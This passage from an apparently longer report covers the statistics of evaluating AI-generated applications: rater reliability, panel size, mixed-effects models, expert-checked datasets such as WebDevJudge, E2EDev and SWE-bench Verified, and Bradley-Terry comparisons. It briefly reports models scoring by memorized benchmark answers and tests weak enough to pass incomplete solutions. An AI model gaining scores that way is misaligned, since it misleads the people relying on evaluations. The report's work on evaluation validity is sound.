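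| Criterion | Krippendorff's alpha | ICC, average of three ratings | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.328 | 0.596 | 9 |
| Typography | 0.334 | 0.609 | 8 |
| Graphics and imagery | 0.346 | 0.614 | 8 |
| Layout | 0.431 | 0.694 | 6 |
| Component consistency | 0.399 | 0.672 | 6 |
| Visual style consistency | 0.366 | 0.635 | 7 |
| Quality of the text | 0.334 | 0.610 | 8 |
| Fit of images and text | 0.402 | 0.667 | 6 |

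In Deng and colleagues' data, the ICC of a single rating ranged from 0.329 to 0.431, and averaging three ratings raised it to between 0.596 and 0.694, as the formula predicts. This match isn't independent evidence for the formula, because for the type of ICC they used, the value for three ratings follows algebraically from the value for one. Wong and Paritosh's experiment does test the formula, because they compared two sets of averages collected separately.

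To find the number of raters needed for a reliability of 0.8, we can solve the formula for $k$:

$$k = \frac{0.8\,(1-r)}{0.2\,r} = \frac{4\,(1-r)}{r}$$

This gives 8.2 raters for color and 5.3 for layout, which round up to nine and six. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by AI models, used the same calculation with a target of 0.75 to decide how many ratings each drawing needed.

These numbers don't transfer directly to a comparison of software generators. Deng and colleagues used a reference collection of real websites, pages from public data sets and some AI-generated pages, not applications that competing tools had built from the same prompts. The criteria concern what is visible in a screenshot, so the results also provide no evidence about functional completeness.

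Generated applications could need more or fewer raters than the web pages did. Different designers rated different pages, so differences in how harshly they scored counted as error. Those differences would cancel if every rater scored every tool, so fewer raters would be needed. But applications built from the same prompt may be more alike than 1,395 assorted web pages, which would lower the ICC and increase the number of raters needed.

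### More raters or more prompts

Reliability describes how well a panel can tell applications apart. To decide which tool is better, readers need to know how large the error is in the difference between the tools' averages. In a crossed design, where $R$ raters score both tools' applications for $T$ prompts, the variance of that difference is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B) = 2\left(\frac{a}{R}+\frac{b}{T}+\frac{c}{RT}\right)$$

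- $a$ is the variance of the raters' differing leanings toward a tool. A leaning affects all of a rater's scores for that tool, so only more raters can average it out.
- $b$ is the variation across prompts. A tool may happen to do unusually well on a booking page and badly on a game, and only more prompts can average this out.
- $c$ is the noise in a single score. Every additional score helps to reduce it.

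The formula includes a factor of 2 because both tools' averages contain these errors. It omits severity and the difficulty of prompts that are equally hard for both tools because these cancel out.

The next table uses the invented values $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.4$ and $c = 0.6$. The standard error is the square root of the variance and measures the typical size of the error in the difference.

| Raters | Prompts | Scores per tool | Standard error |
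|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.12 |

In the invented study of Tool A and Tool B, three raters and ten prompts produced a gap of 0.4 in functional completeness. With these values the standard error is 0.43, so chance could easily have produced the whole gap. Ten times as many raters would lower the standard error only to 0.30, because the ten prompts contribute 0.28. Ten times as many prompts would lower it to 0.28, of which the three raters' leanings contribute 0.26. (These contributions combine by adding their squares.) Using 10 raters and 30 prompts requires the same 300 scores per tool and gives a lower standard error than either.

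The formula comes from generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores by source to predict how reliable other study designs would be. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a single human rater needed at least four writing prompts per task type to reach the target reliability, while two raters needed only two prompts. More prompts could make up for fewer raters in that study, but this works only when the raters' biases are small.

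The theory distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of the things rated, from absolute error, which also includes severity (*How many prompts, models, and runs?*, 2026). The two versions of the ICC differ in the same way.

### A study in which three raters were too few

Sadab and Sakhawat audited their own benchmark in *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) and found that raters' leanings had determined the result. Eight AI models summarized the emotion of each of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent speakers rated every summary from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 scores.

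The usual analysis averages the three raters' scores for each sentence and then compares the models across sentences. This method gave statistically significant differences for 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but it treats the raters as fixed, so its conclusions apply only to these three people. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated them as a sample from a larger group of possible raters, none of the 28 differences was significant.

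The raters disagreed about the models more than the models' averages differed. The F statistic compares the variation between averages with the variation expected from error, and should be around 1 if there are no real differences. It was 18.62 when only the noise in single scores counted as error, and 0.59 when the raters' differing preferences among the models counted as error. Leaving out one rater changed which model ranked first in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came first with one pair of raters and last with another.

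The raters disagreed partly about length. One rater's scores rose by 0.33 points for each additional emoji and another's by 0.09, while the third's hardly changed. The best and worst models were only 0.34 points apart overall, so one person's taste for longer answers could easily affect the ranking.

Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking, with a coefficient of 0.8, would take 27 raters, and that with only three raters, no number of sentences would be enough. The figure of 27 is probably too low, because they appear to have treated the observed differences between the models' averages as real, although an F of 0.59 is no evidence that they are. They also acknowledge that three raters allow only imprecise estimates. Their point about adding sentences still holds, because the term $a/R$ doesn't depend on the number of prompts.

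### Biases that the whole panel shares

The variance formula covers only errors that differ from rater to rater, from prompt to prompt or from score to score. A halo effect that adds 0.1 points to every rater's score for Tool A is just as large with 30 raters as with 3. A larger panel can make matters worse, because its smaller standard error gives readers more confidence in a wrong result.

The Spearman-Brown formula can't detect a shared bias either. Raters who share one agree more closely, which raises $r$ and the calculated reliability of their average. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applied the formula to a panel of AI judges. It notes that the formula assumes interchangeable raters, and it treats the result as an upper bound.

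Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, examined a case where three experts and five crowdworkers (people recruited online for small tasks) had rated the same 1,600 text summaries on four qualities. Both panels' averages were reliable, with reliabilities of 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts and 0.82 to 0.83 for the crowdworkers, yet the correlation between the two averages was at most 0.07.

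Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the scores were not random. They depended partly on which article was being summarized, but the system that wrote the summary explained only about 1 percent of their variation, compared with 18 to 34 percent of the variation in the experts' scores. Adding more crowdworkers of the same kind would have made the average even more reliable, but still nearly useless for comparing the systems.

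The experts saw one another's first-round scores before their second round, so their errors were not independent and their reliability is probably inflated. Narayanan claims only that the panels were not interchangeable, not that the experts were right. A team that rates generated applications could check whether its scores depend on the choice of panel by having a second panel with a different background rate some of the applications.

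### Thirty ratings from three people

The three raters in the example study gave Tool A 30 scores for functional completeness. These scores aren't independent, because each rater's ten scores share that rater's leaning and each application's three scores concern the same software.

Subtracting each rater's score for Tool B from the same rater's score for Tool A on each prompt gives 30 differences. With the invented values, each difference has a variance of 2 × (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.6) = 2.2. Treating the differences as independent would give their average a standard error of $\sqrt{2.2/30}$, or 0.27, but the correct value is 0.43. A gap of 0.6 would then look statistically significant, at more than two standard errors, although it is only 1.4 times the correct standard error.

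The 30 differences contain about as much information as 12 independent ones. With 100 prompts and the same three raters, the 300 differences would contain about as much as 28 independent ones.

If every pair of ratings has the same correlation $\rho$, there is a simple formula for how many independent ratings $N$ of them are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

The equivalent number of independent ratings can never exceed $1/\rho$. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applied the formula to AI models that rated the same item ten times, and found that the ten ratings were typically equivalent to between one and two independent ones. For the most consistent model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number from 1.116 to 1.123. Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. The nine AI judges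 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) shared so many errors that they were equivalent to about two independent judges.

Ignoring the dependence between ratings produces false positives. In simulations of human ratings of summaries, *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found a false-positive rate above the intended 5 percent, even with 60 raters. It recommends averaging the ratings until the remaining observations are independent or using a mixed-effects model.

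### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the difference between tools while allowing for differences between raters and between prompts. For panel scores, it can take this form:

$$x_{t,p,r} = m_t + u_r + w_{t,r} + v_p + z_{t,p} + e_{t,p,r}$$

Here $x_{t,p,r}$ is rater $r$'s score for tool $t$ on prompt $p$, and $m_t$ is the tool's average quality. The random intercept $u_r$ is the rater's general level, which is low for a severe rater. The random slope $w_{t,r}$ is the rater's leaning toward or against the tool. For prompts, $v_p$ and $z_{t,p}$ are the corresponding intercept and slope, and $e_{t,p,r}$ is noise. The model treats the raters and prompts as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each of these terms varies.

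The rater intercept is most useful when some scores are missing. If a severe rater skipped Tool B's application, the model can estimate that rater's severity from the other applications and adjust for it. This requires raters to have scored some of the same applications. If one group of raters scored only Tool A and another only Tool B, the model can't distinguish a harsher group from a worse tool.

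In a complete crossed design, where every rater scores every system, the raters' intercepts make little difference because the systems are already compared within each rater's scores. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about question categories in which every AI model gets a score.

A model with only random intercepts assumes that all raters see the same gap between the tools. In both panels compared earlier, Tool A led by an average of 0.4, but the individual raters' gaps were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 in the first panel and 1.5, 0.2 and −0.5 in the second. The model treats the disagreement among the second panel's raters as noise in individual scores and divides it by the number of scores. Adding prompts therefore makes the result look more certain, even if one of the three raters consistently prefers Tool B.

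With random slopes, the model includes this disagreement in its standard error. Using just the three differences on each panel gives a standard error of 0.15 for the first and 0.59 for the second. For a sample of three, a 95 percent confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, so even the first panel's interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.1. Its raters all prefer Tool A, but three people are too few to show that raters in general would.

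*Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* measured how leaving out slopes affects false positives in a different kind of simulated experiment, which tested whether several factors influence one another's effects. The intercept-only model's false positive rate was 6.9 percent with 4 repetitions per condition and 19.7 percent with 16. The rate for the model with all the slopes stayed between 4.6 and 6.2 percent. More repetitions made the intercept-only model worse because its standard error shrank when it shouldn't have.

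Many studies describe their models in too little detail for readers to tell whether they included slopes. *ScholarEval* (2025), a study of automated feedback on research ideas, used a mixed-effects model because some of its experts might rate consistently higher or lower than others. That is a good reason to give each expert an intercept, but the adjustment the paper describes wouldn't capture an expert's preference for one of the two systems. Ortiz and colleagues also used a mixed-effects model in their comparison of generated web applications.

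Slopes are hard to estimate from small panels. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) fitted intercepts and slopes for raters and items to several sets of human ratings, and had to simplify the model partly because the fit did not converge. With three raters, the variation in leanings has to be estimated from only three people, and the estimate may be zero. In that case, researchers do better to publish the difference between each rater's scores for the tools and limit their claim to that panel.

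A study usually turns out to need more raters when its analysis accounts for how each rater behaves across items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), this adjustment raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one data set and from 9 to 20 in another.

### Mean or median

Some studies combine scores with the median instead of the mean. If three raters give an application 4, 4 and 1, the mean is 3 and the median is 4. The median is better if the third rater was careless or clicked the wrong button. But if that rater was the only one to notice that the booking form doesn't save anything, the median ignores the most important score. A quick look at the application would show which happened, and is better than a fixed rule of always using the mean or always using the median.

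If rating errors follow a bell curve, the median of three scores also has an error variance about 35 percent larger than the mean's. The median of three whole numbers is always a whole number, so it hides small differences between applications. Wong and Paritosh point out that the mean is the only common method of combining ratings for which researchers can calculate the reliability of the result directly from the reliability of single ratings. For a small panel, it is usually better to report the mean and publish all the individual scores with it.

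### Why an automated judge can agree so well with an average

Tests by He and colleagues showed that an automated judge has an easier target than the human raters when researchers compare the judge with the panel's median but compare the humans with one another. Using the panel's average also gives the judge an advantage, and we can calculate its size from the raters' reliability.

If errors are independent, the expected correlation between two sets of scores that measure the same quality is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For two single raters, each with reliability $r$, this is $\sqrt{r \cdot r} = r$. For a single rater and the average of $k$ others, which has reliability $r_k$, it is $\sqrt{r \cdot r_k}$. If $r$ is 0.4, the correlation between two raters is 0.40, but one rater's correlation is 0.52 with the average of three others and 0.63 with the average of 80.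 An automated judge exactly as accurate as one human would have the same correlation with those averages, so it would seem more accurate than humans, whose correlation with each other is only 0.40.

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) had the data to check this, from 80 trained raters who all scored the same 140 samples of language learners' speech. The average correlation between two raters was 0.39. The correlation between one rater and the consensus was between 0.57 and 0.62, depending on the criterion, and the formula predicts about 0.60.

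The mismatch can produce misleading conclusions. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), pairs of human experts had an average correlation of 0.158. An AI judge's correlation with the average of all 16 experts was well above 0.158, and the paper concludes that the judge follows the experts' collective opinion more consistently than the experts follow one another. But by the formula, a single expert should have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, so the judge's correlation would have to exceed 0.34 to show that it follows the group more closely than a typical expert does.

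One fair method, which He and colleagues also used, is to compare each human with the rest of the panel. When *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) did this, GPT-5 still did better than 29 of the 36 participants, which suggests that an automated judge can predict a group's average opinion better than most of its members. The study also calculated how many humans it would take to match the judge, a number that is easier to interpret than a correlation.

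Researchers can also compare the judge with one rater at a time instead of with an average. He and colleagues did this for ratings of how well commit messages explained the reason for a change. GPT-4's average alpha with the individual raters was 0.65, slightly below the humans' 0.69 with one another and lower than GPT-4's agreement with the panel's median.

On Deng and colleagues' web pages, GPT-5.4's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with the designers' average scores. From the reliabilities in the study, we would expect a single designer to reach about 0.48 with the average of three others. The model's apparent advantage over one designer may be due to the fact that it rated all 1,395 pages, while the designers took turns. Differences in severity between designers lower their expected correlation, so a single designer who rated every page might have matched the model.

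On average, GPT-5.4 also scored the pages 0.81 points higher than the designers did. This difference doesn't affect the correlation, but Deng and colleagues corrected for it before using the model's scores as an absolute measure of quality.

The choice of panel can matter more than any of these adjustments. Narayanan compared one AI judge's ratings of the 1,600 summaries with each panel's averages. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' averages, depending on which quality was rated, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' averages.

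## What expert-verified datasets achieve

Averaging over more raters can't repair a prompt that nobody understands or a test that rejects working software. Researchers try to avoid such errors by using expert-verified datasets, in which qualified people have checked some of the material beforehand. They may have checked the task prompts, the list of requirements, the tests or the reference labels. A reference label is the answer that researchers treat as correct, such as which of two applications is better. This table gives an example of each for the hair salon's booking page:

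| What experts check | Possible fault | Error that the check removes |
|---|---|---|
| Task prompt | It asks for "a salon website" without mentioning booking | Raters mark an application down for lacking something nobody requested |
| List of requirements | It omits canceling a booking | Raters count different features, or all miss the same one |
| Tests | One looks for a button labeled "Book", but the button reads "Reserve" | Working functions fail, or broken ones pass |
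| Reference labels | A user voted for the prettier page without trying the form | Researchers treat a careless judgment as the right answer |

These checks don't make the people who score the results less biased. Even with a clear prompt, a harsh rater still gives low scores, and a rater who likes Tool A's colors may give it an extra point for completeness. Reference labels are human judgments too, so experts who correct them may replace a user's bias with their own. Readers also need to know which of these the experts checked, because a dataset with excellent tests can still have unclear prompts.

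### Checked labels in WebDevJudge

In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) created a dataset for testing how well AI models judge web applications. They started with 10,501 requests from WebDev Arena, a website where people request an application, see versions from two AI models and vote.

AI models did most of the prompt checking. After removing duplicates, Li and colleagues had 6,730 requests, and they kept the 2,460 that a model considered safe, clear and rich in interaction. This makes the applications easier to judge but the requests less typical. In the model's instructions, a site for selling craft chocolate bars is an example of 5 out of 10 for interaction. The cutoff was 8, so an ordinary request like that would have been excluded. The researchers then removed applications that did not run, sampled 700 pairs, and dropped 46 during labeling, leaving 654.

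The researchers doubted that a single user's vote was a good reference label, so two experts tried both applications in 100 of the pairs and chose a winner or a tie. For 50 pairs, the researchers also wrote a "rubric tree", a checklist of yes-or-no questions arranged in branches. Separate branches cover the application's purpose, its visible elements, and its interactive functions. The answers add up to a score for each branch and for the whole application. Two people then judged the 50 pairs using the checklist as a reference.

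| Who agreed | Pairs | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts, no checklist | 100 | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Experts and original users, no checklist | 100 | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Two experts, with checklist | 50 | 92.0% | 95.5% |

Most of the rise from 65.0 to 92.0 percent concerns ties, which makes it less impressive than it looks. If the last column covers only the pairs for which both experts picked a winner, we can estimate roughly how they disagreed. Without the checklist, they gave different answers for 35 of the 100 pairs. They picked opposite winners for at most six of these, and for at least 29, one expert picked a winner and the other saw a tie. With the checklist, they differed on four of the 50 pairs and picked opposite winners for one or two of them. Even without a checklist, the experts rarely disagreed about which application was better, and most of their disagreements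 were about whether the difference was large enough to count.

The checklist may not be the only reason people disagreed less about ties. The two samples had different pairs, and the second may have been easier. Li and colleagues' guidelines for using the checklists also tell people to state a preference whenever there is an important and discernible difference, which would reduce disagreement about ties even without a checklist.

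In the final dataset, 17 percent of the labels are ties, and the rest divide almost evenly between the two applications. If the experts used the three answers in the same proportions, they would agree by chance on about 38 percent of the pairs, and kappa would be about 0.44 without the checklist and 0.87 with it.

A shared checklist can also raise agreement without making the labels more valid. If the checklist for a booking page has no question about double bookings, both experts may overlook them and agree on the wrong winner. Li and colleagues do not report how often the checklist labels matched the original users' votes, which would have given an outside standard for comparison. A checklist probably still improves the labels for functional completeness, because it makes both experts try the same functions.

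Writing a checklist by hand took about 20 minutes, not counting background research. At that rate, checklists for 654 pairs would take 218 hours, so an AI model wrote them for most of the dataset. When a third person used AI-written checklists for the same 50 pairs, agreement was still 90.0 percent with ties counted. The AI-written checklists averaged about 30 questions, and just over half concerned visible elements, which can be present even if the page doesn't work. Li and colleagues found that some checklists were too specific or too broad, especially when the request was general.

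### Automated judges on the checked labels

In 2025, GPT-4.1, the best automated judge in the study, matched the experts' labels for 70.34 percent of the pairs, compared with 84.56 percent for a human. Excluding ties raised GPT-4.1's agreement to 83.49 percent, so ties accounted for much of its disagreement with the experts too.

Checked labels can also help explain how a judge goes wrong. Li and colleagues wrote a separate set of 502 small tasks, such as clicking a tab and seeing a list, and people tried each one to see whether it worked. GPT-4.1, which only read the code, recognized 90.0 percent of the working functions, but 27.9 percent of those it called working were broken. An AI agent that operated the applications was more often right when it called a function working, but it recognized only 70.3 percent of the working ones, partly because it got lost or missed a button. An agreement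 rate alone would not show this difference, because both judges were correct on 75.1 percent of the tasks.

More recent AI judges have the same difficulty with broken functions. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, gave AI judges a record of an agent using each application. On 412 game requirements checked by a person, this raised accuracy from 77.0 to 81.6 percent. The higher figure is the average of 92.1 percent for working requirements and 71.1 percent for broken ones.

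Chi and colleagues also tested judges on 6,858 votes by ordinary users, with ties removed. Gemini 3 Flash matched 65.6 percent of the votes when it had only the code and 69.1 percent when it also had the record of use. Both rates are well below the 83.49 percent that GPT-4.1, an older model, reached on the experts' labels. The applications differed, so the comparison is loose, but users' votes are probably harder to predict than experts' labels. Even Li and colleagues' experts matched only 77.4 percent of users' votes with ties left out. A vote depends on the user's taste and attention, which a judge can't know from the two applications alone.

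### Drafting by AI and checking by people in E2EDev

Experts can also check the requirements and tests, which takes far more work than labeling pairs. For *E2EDev*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) divided this work between AI agents and people. The dataset consists of 46 small web applications, such as calculators and games, with 244 requirements and 703 tests. It is not the same as E2EDevBench, the benchmark of Python projects.

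The researchers took existing applications from GitHub, a website where developers share code, and processed each one as follows:

1. An AI model gave every important button and field a fixed name, so that the same tests could find them in any version of the application.
2. AI agents read the code and drafted a list of requirements. People compared the list with what the application actually did and corrected it.
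3. Another agent drafted test cases in plain language, each with a starting situation, a user action and an expected result. Five people reviewed them and added unusual cases that the agent had missed.
4. A further agent turned each test case into a program, ran it on the original application, and used the error messages to correct it. If it still failed after six attempts, a person took over.

People had to correct about 20 percent of the requirements and nearly half of the test cases. Liu, Huang and colleagues attribute the high rate for test cases mainly to vague wording, not to conflicts with the requirements. A dataset of unchecked AI drafts would have contained many faults. The process took an average of 3.5 hours per application.

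The fixed names and detailed requirements make the tests fair. For example, the prompt for an on-screen piano states the name each key must have and that a pressed key must stay highlighted for 150 milliseconds. A tool that ignores these details has failed to follow the prompt. But the requirements average 64 words each, and few users would write in such detail, so E2EDev provides little evidence of how well a tool interprets a short request.

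The paper compares this process with an earlier attempt in which five people wrote requirements and tests with the help of a chatbot. Agreement on test cases rose from a kappa of 0.23 to about 0.79, but the comparison greatly favors the new process. Unlike the later reviewers, the five people in the earlier attempt had no background in software testing. The 0.23 also came from just 14 test cases they wrote for one application, so it apparently measures whether they thought of the same tests, not whether they judged a given test correct. In the new process, reviewers had to repeat their work until kappa exceeded 0.7, which guarantees high agreement on the tests that remain.

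A later audit is better evidence. Five outside experts joined the original five, and all ten judged 100 of the finished test cases without seeing earlier judgments, with a kappa of 0.81. But the original five had helped create the dataset, so a separate kappa for the outsiders would have been more convincing.

Even a checked test can miss an obvious failure. In E2EDev's sample test for the piano, one step requires the application to play a sound, but the code for that step is empty and always passes. A silent piano would pass the whole test as long as its keys lit up correctly. All of E2EDev's tests run successfully on the original applications, but this shows only that each test passes on one correct program. The researchers could check whether the tests fail on broken programs by removing a function, such as the sound, and running them again.

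### SWE-bench Verified

The best-known example of large-scale verification is SWE-bench, which tests repairs to existing programs. An AI tool gets the description of a problem from one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to change the code to fix it. The tests come from the human developers' original fix. Some check that the problem is gone, and others check that everything else still works.

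Many of these tests were unfair. In one task, the problem described is that a function ignores a setting called "copy", but the tests require a warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a separate discussion. A tool given only the description has almost no chance of producing that wording.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers checked 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently graded each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. Grades of 0 and 1 meant a minor problem at most, while 2 and 3 meant a severe one. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three developers gave it a 2 or 3 on either question.

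Under this rule, grades of 0, 0 and 2 remove a task because the highest grade decides, whereas their average of 0.67 would keep it. Suppose each developer notices a serious fault 70 percent of the time and wrongly reports one in 10 percent of sound tasks. If their errors are independent, three developers together will catch 97 percent of the faulty tasks but also discard 27 percent of the sound ones. Losing that many sound tasks is reasonable when there are plenty of tasks. The rule would be a poor way to combine scores for generated applications, because one harsh rater would decide every result.

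The developers marked 38.3 percent of the tasks as too vague and 61.1 percent as having unfair tests. After also counting other major problems, OpenAI dropped 68.3 percent of the 1,699 tasks and selected 500 from the rest. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2 percent on the new set, compared with 16 percent on the original. Some of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which would be expected if the developers had removed impossible tasks.

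An impossible task lowers every tool's score without necessarily changing the tools' ranking. The ranking can change if one tool's output happens to match what the tests require.

### What later audits found

In 2026, OpenAI went back to the verified set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks, 27.6 percent of the set, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks:

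- In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow and demanded a particular way of solving the problem. One imported a function by a name that the description never mentions.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and checked for functions that the description did not request. In one case, the original fix had solved three problems, but the description covered only one.
- The other 5.1 percent had various other faults.

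The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because its model often failed them. It amounts to 82 faulty tasks, or at least 16.4 percent of the full set of 500. A tool that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6 percent, and the best published score at the time was 80.9 percent. The faults hardly mattered when tools scored 33 percent, but at 80.9 percent they accounted for most of the remaining gap.

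Three developers per task had missed these faults despite a rule designed to catch as many as possible. One likely reason is that a narrow test looks reasonable next to the solution it came from. To see that it is unfair, a reviewer has to think of another correct solution that would fail it. Reviewers of generated applications could make this easier by trying the tests on several good applications from different tools before finalizing the tests.

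OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the tasks and solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included a setting it had learned from the project's release notes. This threatens internal validity, because a model can outscore another by having memorized more of the answers, and checking the tests more carefully doesn't fix that.

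OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but soon found similar faults in it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter marked 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks as suspicious. Five engineers then reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent of the benchmark. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had marked, so the benchmark may contain more broken tasks.

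Some faults in SWE-bench Pro raise the tools' scores, because the tests check too little and accept incomplete solutions. Engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent in the review by agents. An audit of only failed tasks will tend to miss such faults, since weak tests lead to passes.

### Who counts as an expert

Papers use the word "expert" for people with very different qualifications:

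| Dataset | What people checked | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| WebDevJudge | Reference labels | Two of the paper's authors, with backgrounds in computer science and software engineering |
| E2EDev | Requirements and tests | Master's and PhD students in computer science, preferably with courses in testing or development |
| SWE-bench Verified | Prompts and tests | 93 developers with Python experience who had passed an entry test |

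A student who has taken a testing course can check whether a piano key lights up, but judging whether a test would reject a valid repair to a large program takes more experience. An entry test, like OpenAI's, is better evidence of competence than a job title. OpenAI's engineers first graded 50 tasks carefully, and candidates had to pass a test based on these before they could take part. The developers who passed did not necessarily know the projects whose tasks they checked, although they had time to study them.

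A project's maintainers know it best and decide which changes to accept. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Their reasons could include poor code quality, which tests of behavior don't measure.

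Maintainers are not perfectly consistent either. When METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68 percent. Some standards may have changed since the original decisions, but a study that blamed the AI for every rejection would have overstated its faults. METR therefore reports the AI results relative to that 68 percent, and other studies with expert reviewers could do the same.

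Expertise also helps little without access to the running software. In *WebCoder* (2026), professional annotators with web development experience compared screenshots of applications from different AI models. They disagreed mostly about interactions, such as whether a filter narrowed a list correctly, which cannot be confirmed from a screenshot.

Authors who do the checking for their own study have a stake in the result, as they do when they rate their own system. The risk of bias is smaller in WebDevJudge because the applications came from other companies' models and the authors had no tool to promote. But they designed the checklist method and benefited from high agreement. As co-authors, they probably also shared assumptions about the task, so two strangers using the same checklist might agree less often. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may reflect the shared biases of a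 small professional group.

### When experts and users differ for good reason

Low agreement between experts and users can reflect different criteria rather than mistakes by the users. WebDevJudge's guidelines tell experts to put working functions before appearance unless the request focuses on design. A user who wants ideas for a salon's website may reasonably prefer a beautiful page with a broken form.

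Experts' ratings are more trustworthy than users' on questions with a checkable answer. Experts are more likely to try an invalid date, reload the page to see whether a booking is still there, or notice that the login accepts any password. If an expert can show that the form loses bookings, a user's high score for completeness is wrong.

Users know better than experts what they need and whether they find the software pleasant. An expert may consider a calendar easy to use because it works like others they have used, while a salon owner who has never used one can't work out how to see next week. A panel of experts would therefore overestimate how easy it is for its intended users. Experts also disagree with each other about taste, as the ratings by professional designers showed.

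Researchers comparing generated applications can therefore have experts check the prompts, requirements and tests, and then use these to measure functional completeness. For user experience, they should ask people like the intended users and leave their answers unchanged.

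## Separate ratings compared with side-by-side judgments

Raters can compare two applications built from the same prompt and choose the better one, instead of scoring each separately. For the hair salon, a rater would use the booking pages from Tool A and Tool B and pick one, or in some studies declare a tie. The rater doesn't have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4, and how harshly the rater scores in general has no effect, but a bias toward one tool still has its full effect.

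### Turning choices into scores

The simplest score is the win rate, the share of a tool's comparisons that it won. A win rate depends on the opponents, however. In this invented example, raters compare four tools in three pairings:

| Pairing | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 40 | A wins 30, B wins 10 |
| B against C | 30 | B wins 20, C wins 10 |
| D against C | 30 | D wins 24, C wins 6 |

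Tool D has a higher win rate than Tool A, 80 percent to 75. But D faced only C, the weakest of the four.

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, takes the opponents into account. It gives each tool a strength $\lambda$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}$$

A beat B three times as often as it lost, so A's strength is three times B's. By the same reasoning, B's is twice C's, and D's is four times C's. If we set C's strength to 1, B's is 2, D's is 4 and A's is 6. The model therefore ranks A above D and predicts that A would beat D in 6/(6+4), or 60 percent, of comparisons, although no rater has seen that pairing.

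With more pairings, one set of strengths rarely matches every result exactly, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. No strengths will fit well if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. This can happen if raters notice appearance in one pairing and function in another.

Many papers use the logarithm of the strength, $\beta = \ln\lambda$, which turns the formula into

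$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

The basic model treats all raters as equally careful. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, add a quality $q$ for each rater, the probability that the rater makes a real judgment instead of guessing:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = q\,\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j} + (1-q)\,\frac{1}{2}$$

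If careful raters prefer A to B 75 percent of the time, an otherwise careful rater who guesses half the time will pick A in 62.5 percent of comparisons. The researchers tested a model that accounts for rater quality on comparisons of 28 image compression methods, repeatedly drawing new panels from the same raters. It identified the best method in 99.3 percent of the panels, while a model that ignores rater quality did so in 75.3 percent. When they used only raters who had passed a check of their eyesight and screen, both models succeeded about 99 percent of the time or more. Two of the three researchers worked for a company that sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the data.

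Their model estimates a rater's quality from agreement with the overall ranking, so a rater with unusual but consistent taste can look careless.

### Three tools, rated both ways

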